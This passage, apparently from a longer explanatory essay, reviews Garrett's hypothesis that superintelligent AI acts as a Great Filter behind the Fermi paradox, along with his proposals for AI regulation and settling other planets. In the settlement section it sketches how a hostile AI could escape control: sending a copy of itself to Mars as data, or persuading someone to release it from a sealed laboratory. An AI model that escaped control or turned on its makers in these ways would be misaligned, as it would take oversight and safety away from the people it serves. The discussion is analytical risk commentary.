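Here α is the rate of growth. Below a level $K_{\min}$ the civilisation's signals are too weak or primitive for us to detect, and above $K_{\max}$ it uses methods that our instruments cannot pick up. The times at which it passes these two levels are

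$$t_1 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\min}}{K_0}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\max}}{K_0}$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $K_0$ and gives the length of the window:

$$\tau_d = t_2 - t_1 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}$$

Garrett assumes that a technology improves by a factor of about a million in the window between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so this window lasts about 20 doubling times. If technology doubles every T years, its growth rate is α = ln 2 / T and the window is ln(10⁶)/α. For a doubling time of 5 years, α is about 0.14 per year and the window is about 100 years.

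| Growth | Doubling time | α per year | Detection window | Detectable civilisations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, pre-industrial | 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years | 20 |
| Moderate, late 20th century | 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years | 5 |
| Rapid, early AI | 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years | 1 |
| Post-biological | under 1 year | over 0.7 | under 20 years | under 0.2 |

The last column uses the same optimistic Drake factors as the 2024 paper, so the number of detectable civilisations is 0.01 times the window in years. Garrett himself calculates this for windows of 100 to 200 years and again gets one or two civilisations. In the 2024 paper, that window was the time before a civilisation went extinct, but here it is the time before one becomes undetectable. A search that finds nothing would be consistent with either explanation.

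The doubling times are very rough. Garrett takes the 100 and 25 years from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was growing around 1900 and 1950. He chooses 5 years as a reasonable figure for technology in general, although AI and computer chips have improved faster. K has no unit, and it isn't clear what a millionfold improvement in the technology of a whole civilisation would mean. But the window depends on the logarithm of this factor, so raising it from a million to $10^{15}$ would lengthen the window for rapid growth only from 100 to about 250 years.

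Earth's own radio history gives the idea some support. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, notes that between about 1930 and 1990 our radio leakage consisted mostly of narrowband signals from a few powerful broadcasters, the kind of signal most searches look for. Since then it has come increasingly from many weak digital devices that spread their power over many frequencies. Garrett's own simulations indicate that a civilisation with better receivers could still detect the combined output of our phones and radars. Earth is therefore becoming harder to find with the usual searches, but a different kind of search could find it.

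He calls the new explanation a "transcendence filter" and says it does not depend on civilisations being rare or destroying themselves. It also gives him a better reply to the objection about visible machines, because his explanation no longer requires the machines to perish. In the 2025 paper, he says that if people failed to control ASI, a post-biological civilisation might keep evolving and expanding by itself. He doesn't withdraw the earlier hypothesis, and he leaves the fate of the makers open. Near the end he asks whether human intelligence will still be around when other civilisations are discovered, and suggests that our machines may be the ones searching for theirs.

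Like the extinction hypothesis, this one is sensitive to exceptions. Civilisations may develop at different speeds, and Garrett recognises that searches would mostly find the slow ones. Suppose one civilisation in ten is detectable for 2,000 years and the other nine for 20 years each. The average is then 218 years, and more than 90 per cent of the civilisations detectable at any time are slow ones. Garrett also accepts that an advanced AI might build more powerful beacons instead of abandoning radio, or leave automatic transmitters running for thousands of years.

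Waste heat is a bigger problem, since a civilisation produces it whatever communication technology it uses. Garrett says that structures built to collect a star's energy could last for millions of years, and in 2026 he lists their heat among the signs that should far outlast the detection window. A short window can therefore explain why radio searches find nothing, but not why there are no galaxies full of such structures. To explain that, he would still need to show that civilisations' energy use is limited, or that nearly all of them choose to keep it small. The window also doesn't explain why we see no settlers in the Solar System, unless they are here and we have failed to recognise them.

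Garrett still recommends using wide surveys, such as those of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, to look for the heat and for stars that dim in ways no natural process explains. A confirmed structure of this kind around another star would fit his later papers well and would remove one of the observations he used in 2024 to argue that machine civilisations do not last.

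## Garrett's call for AI regulation and for settling other planets

In his 2024 paper, Garrett argues that governments should quickly agree on global rules for AI and that humanity should put more effort into settling other planets. The two measures complement each other because regulation might delay ASI, and a stronger space programme might provide a second home before it arrives.

### Regulation

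Garrett thinks regulation is urgent because people may soon lose control of AI. He writes that most AI in everyday use works within limits that people have set, but that engineers are building systems that improve parts of their own design. He expects later systems to do this without human help. He also thinks rogue states or covert groups will inevitably acquire lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

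In his conclusions, Garrett says that a lifetime of only 100 to 200 years for technological civilizations makes regulation more pressing, but he gets that figure by assuming the disasters he wants to prevent.

Garrett doubts that regulation can work. Countries have different economic and cultural priorities, and each gains an advantage over its rivals by adopting AI early. Even if they agreed on comprehensive rules, some would be tempted to bend them. The technology would probably change faster than the rules could. Regulators would also have to watch an enormous number of researchers across almost every field.

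The last obstacle may be smaller than he suggests, because although AI researchers work almost everywhere, only a few companies can afford the computing power to train the most capable models, and their data centres are hard to hide. One reader of Centauri Dreams worried instead that regulation would leave AI under the control of a few organisations that are already very powerful.

Garrett concludes that regulation will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", and soon afterwards writes that the survival of consciousness in the universe may depend on it. Both can be true, since survival can depend on something unlikely, and he seems to mean the second claim as a statement of the stakes. But his advice is rather thin, because he doesn't say what the rules should forbid, who should enforce them, or what to do if the world can't agree. An agreement among the few countries able to build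 ASI might be enough, and would be easier to reach than a global one.

AI rules in late 2026 fall far short of what Garrett wants, and no treaty stops a country from building ASI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it exempts military uses. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Other limits are voluntary. In Seoul in 2024, for example, 16 AI companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks acceptable.

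If AI is the Great Filter, Garrett's advice also has a problem, because the precautions that a worried species would naturally think of must almost never work. Garrett's numbers imply 100 million civilisations, some of which would surely have noticed the danger and passed laws against it. If only one in 100 had tried strict regulation, and it had worked half the time, 500,000 would have survived, which is far too many for AI to be the Great Filter.

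Garrett could reply that other civilisations misjudged AI and saw the danger too late, perhaps because they had no early warning. The science writer Paul Gilster finds Garrett perhaps "too pessimistic" and suspects that Garrett's idea of what is probable reflects a human outlook. Early warnings also may not be rare. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, the historian Rebecca Charbonneau (2024) quotes the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who in 1965 listed the creation of artificial intelligent beings among the crises that could be fatal to a civilisation. If people on Earth thought of this danger before they had anything like modern AI, other civilisations probably did too.

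Regulation therefore makes more sense if AI is dangerous but isn't the Great Filter. If AI destroyed one civilisation in ten, for example, ordinary laws might well determine which ones survived.

The economist Wim Naudé also considers AI and the Fermi paradox but, unlike Garrett, recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution, and keeping the economy growing until humanity can build human-level AI and expand into the galaxy. He relies partly on the dark forest hypothesis, in which civilisations stay quiet because any other civilisation might destroy them. If the main danger comes from aliens, slowing AI could leave humanity less able to defend itself. But nobody has found aliens, so this seems a weak reason to accept a risk from machines that companies are already trying to build.

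### Settlement

Garrett thinks settling other planets would provide backup populations and let people test advanced AI in isolated places, where a failure wouldn't immediately threaten everyone.

The obvious objection is that an ASI could follow people to other planets. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that in 2012 Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that he wanted to colonise Mars partly to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too. A reader of Centauri Dreams expects the machines to arrive first, since they can withstand greater acceleration.

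Distance would help much more against a war than against a hostile ASI. A nuclear missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, while a trip to Mars usually takes more than six months. A war that automated weapons started and finished within hours might never reach a settlement there, unless the settlers had joined it. The voyage would also act as a quarantine against an engineered virus. But a hostile ASI could kill the settlers by another method. A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so it might even send a copy of itself as data if the settlers had computers that could run it.

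Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on why this matters. More planets give good protection against disasters that strike each one independently, but Ord thinks that an AI with goals hostile to ours would probably affect them all. Suppose each of n planets has a chance p of producing a disaster. If disasters stay local, the chance of losing every planet is

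$$p^n$$

If a disaster on any one planet spreads to all of them, the chance is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 10 per cent risk per planet, settling five planets would cut the chance of extinction to one in 100,000 in the first case and raise it to 41 per cent in the second. The second figure is too high if the settlements are small outposts that would never build their own ASI. But a commenter under *Space settlement and the time of perils* makes the same general point, that more colonies mean more places where somebody could create something that kills everyone.

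Rendall replies that an AI can spread as information only if somebody receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and might cut off contact. Only a few such settlements would need to survive. Another commenter answers that the AI could send a probe, since present spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and that people who depend on machines for air would be easier to kill than people on Earth. Rendall doubts that an AI would bother, and thinks defenders who saw an attack coming from so far away would have an advantage.

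For settlements within the Solar System, the commenter seems to have the better argument. An ASI that killed people on Earth for their energy and space could also take resources from other planets. Isolated settlements could not learn from one another's disasters, but contact would give an AI a way to spread.

The test sites have a similar problem, because researchers would need to get results back. ScienceAlert gives the hypothetical example of an AI working on an asteroid without the resources to escape. A small robotic laboratory like this could be built much sooner than a self-sustaining settlement. But a sealed laboratory on Earth would be far cheaper, and in either place the AI might persuade someone to let it out. Distance would mainly give people more time to react.

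The AI hardware that companies now plan to put in space would be linked to Earth. Ivliev describes a satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, which would carry about 120 kilowatts of AI computing. SpaceX plans a constellation of up to a million of them. Ivliev treats these plans as commercial ambitions that may not succeed. If they do, large amounts of AI hardware will be in orbit long before anyone can live on another planet without help.

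Crewed exploration is much further behind. People last walked on the Moon in 1972, and nobody has been to Mars. NASA's Artemis programme aims to return astronauts to the Moon's surface, and SpaceX wants to build cities beyond Earth. But Ivliev points out that humanity has no off-world system that can repair or copy itself without supplies from Earth, and a settlement would need something close to such a system to outlive Earth.

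On Garrett's timescales, settlement comes too late to protect anyone unless something delays superintelligent AI, so his proposal to settle other planets depends on his proposal to regulate AI. Regulation would have to last only until the settlements could support themselves.

Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for building settlements on other planets, and Gilster worries that humanity may need ASI for the job. Rules that slowed down all AI could slow down settlement too. Garrett doesn't discuss this, but it would be better to restrict systems that redesign themselves and allow the less capable ones that help engineers build rockets and habitats, if regulators could tell them apart.

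### The Conversation essay and the press

In May 2024 Garrett presented the argument in an essay for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The essay focuses on military AI. He describes countries giving more and more power to competing autonomous systems, which could then destroy both civilisation and themselves. He leaves out the engineered virus and the ASI that finds people a nuisance, which makes the essay less vulnerable to the objection that the machines should still be visible.

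Garrett says that governments are reluctant to regulate military AI because it gives them a strategic advantage, and he cites Gaza as a recent example. He adds that rogue organisations would be hard to control even if every country followed strict rules.

He also gives civilisations less time than in the paper. He now estimates a typical lifetime of less than 100 years, roughly the time from 1960, when humanity could first send and receive signals between the stars, to the arrival of ASI in about 2040. That is 80 years, which gives

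$$N = 0.01 \times 80 = 0.8$$

or less than one civilisation in the galaxy at a time, although Garrett still writes of "a handful". The estimate also assumes that disaster comes as soon as ASI does.

Space.com republished the essay as an opinion piece, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, and Phys.org and EarthSky also ran it that month. In the essay, Garrett says his estimate of how many civilisations exist uses "optimistic versions of the Drake equation". Most news reports on his paper left this out.

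The headline of Felton (2024), *New Solution To The Fermi Paradox*, suggests that the Great Filter "Is Nearly Upon Us". The article is more careful. Felton writes that AI "could" destroy alien civilisations and mentions other explanations for the silence, such as that people haven't listened for long enough. The Debrief's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Doom Humanity and Explain We Haven’t Found Alien Civilizations* calls the idea controversial and includes the words "if true". However, it doesn't mention the optimistic assumptions when it says that ASI could cut the lifespan of civilisations to "a mere 200 years".

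Both articles also say that civilisations last 100 to 200 years once they adopt AI. Garrett instead counts from a civilisation's first detectable signals, so by his account humanity has already used up much of that time.

ScienceAlert's article, a reprint from Universe Today, qualifies the hypothesis with "if Garrett is correct" and gives much more space to the two proposals. Advanced Science News' *Could AI be the reason we haven't encountered alien civilizations?* (2024) calls the paper "sensational" and treats an ASI that turns on its makers as a worst case. It describes settlement in time as doubtful but global regulation as possible. None of these reports presents the hypothesis as an established finding.

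Inside Outer Space mentions the optimistic assumptions, and quotes Garrett as saying that civilisations may come and go "without ever overlapping in time". His own numbers don't support this. If one civilisation arises per century and each lasts 150 years, each will overlap with all those that begin within 150 years of it, which is three others on average. But they would usually be much too far apart to exchange messages.

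Much of the published criticism of the two proposals comes from journalists, bloggers and online commenters, and little comes from scholars. The discussion under Rendall's post is about space settlement in general. Charbonneau offers a more scholarly criticism of the tradition Garrett works in, but her article predates his paper and doesn't discuss it.

Charbonneau argues that SETI scientists have repeatedly projected the fears of their own time onto aliens, such as the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War. At a conference in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union combine their nuclear arsenals in one explosion far from Earth, so that aliens might detect the X-rays and both countries would be disarmed at the same time. Garrett says that SETI "holds up a mirror to humanity", and Charbonneau thinks it mostly reflects our own anxieties, because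 we know nothing about how other technological societies develop.

She also argues that such threats come less from technology itself than from how societies choose to use it. This argument applies better to the war Garrett describes than to ASI, because governments can still decide how much independence to give their weapons.
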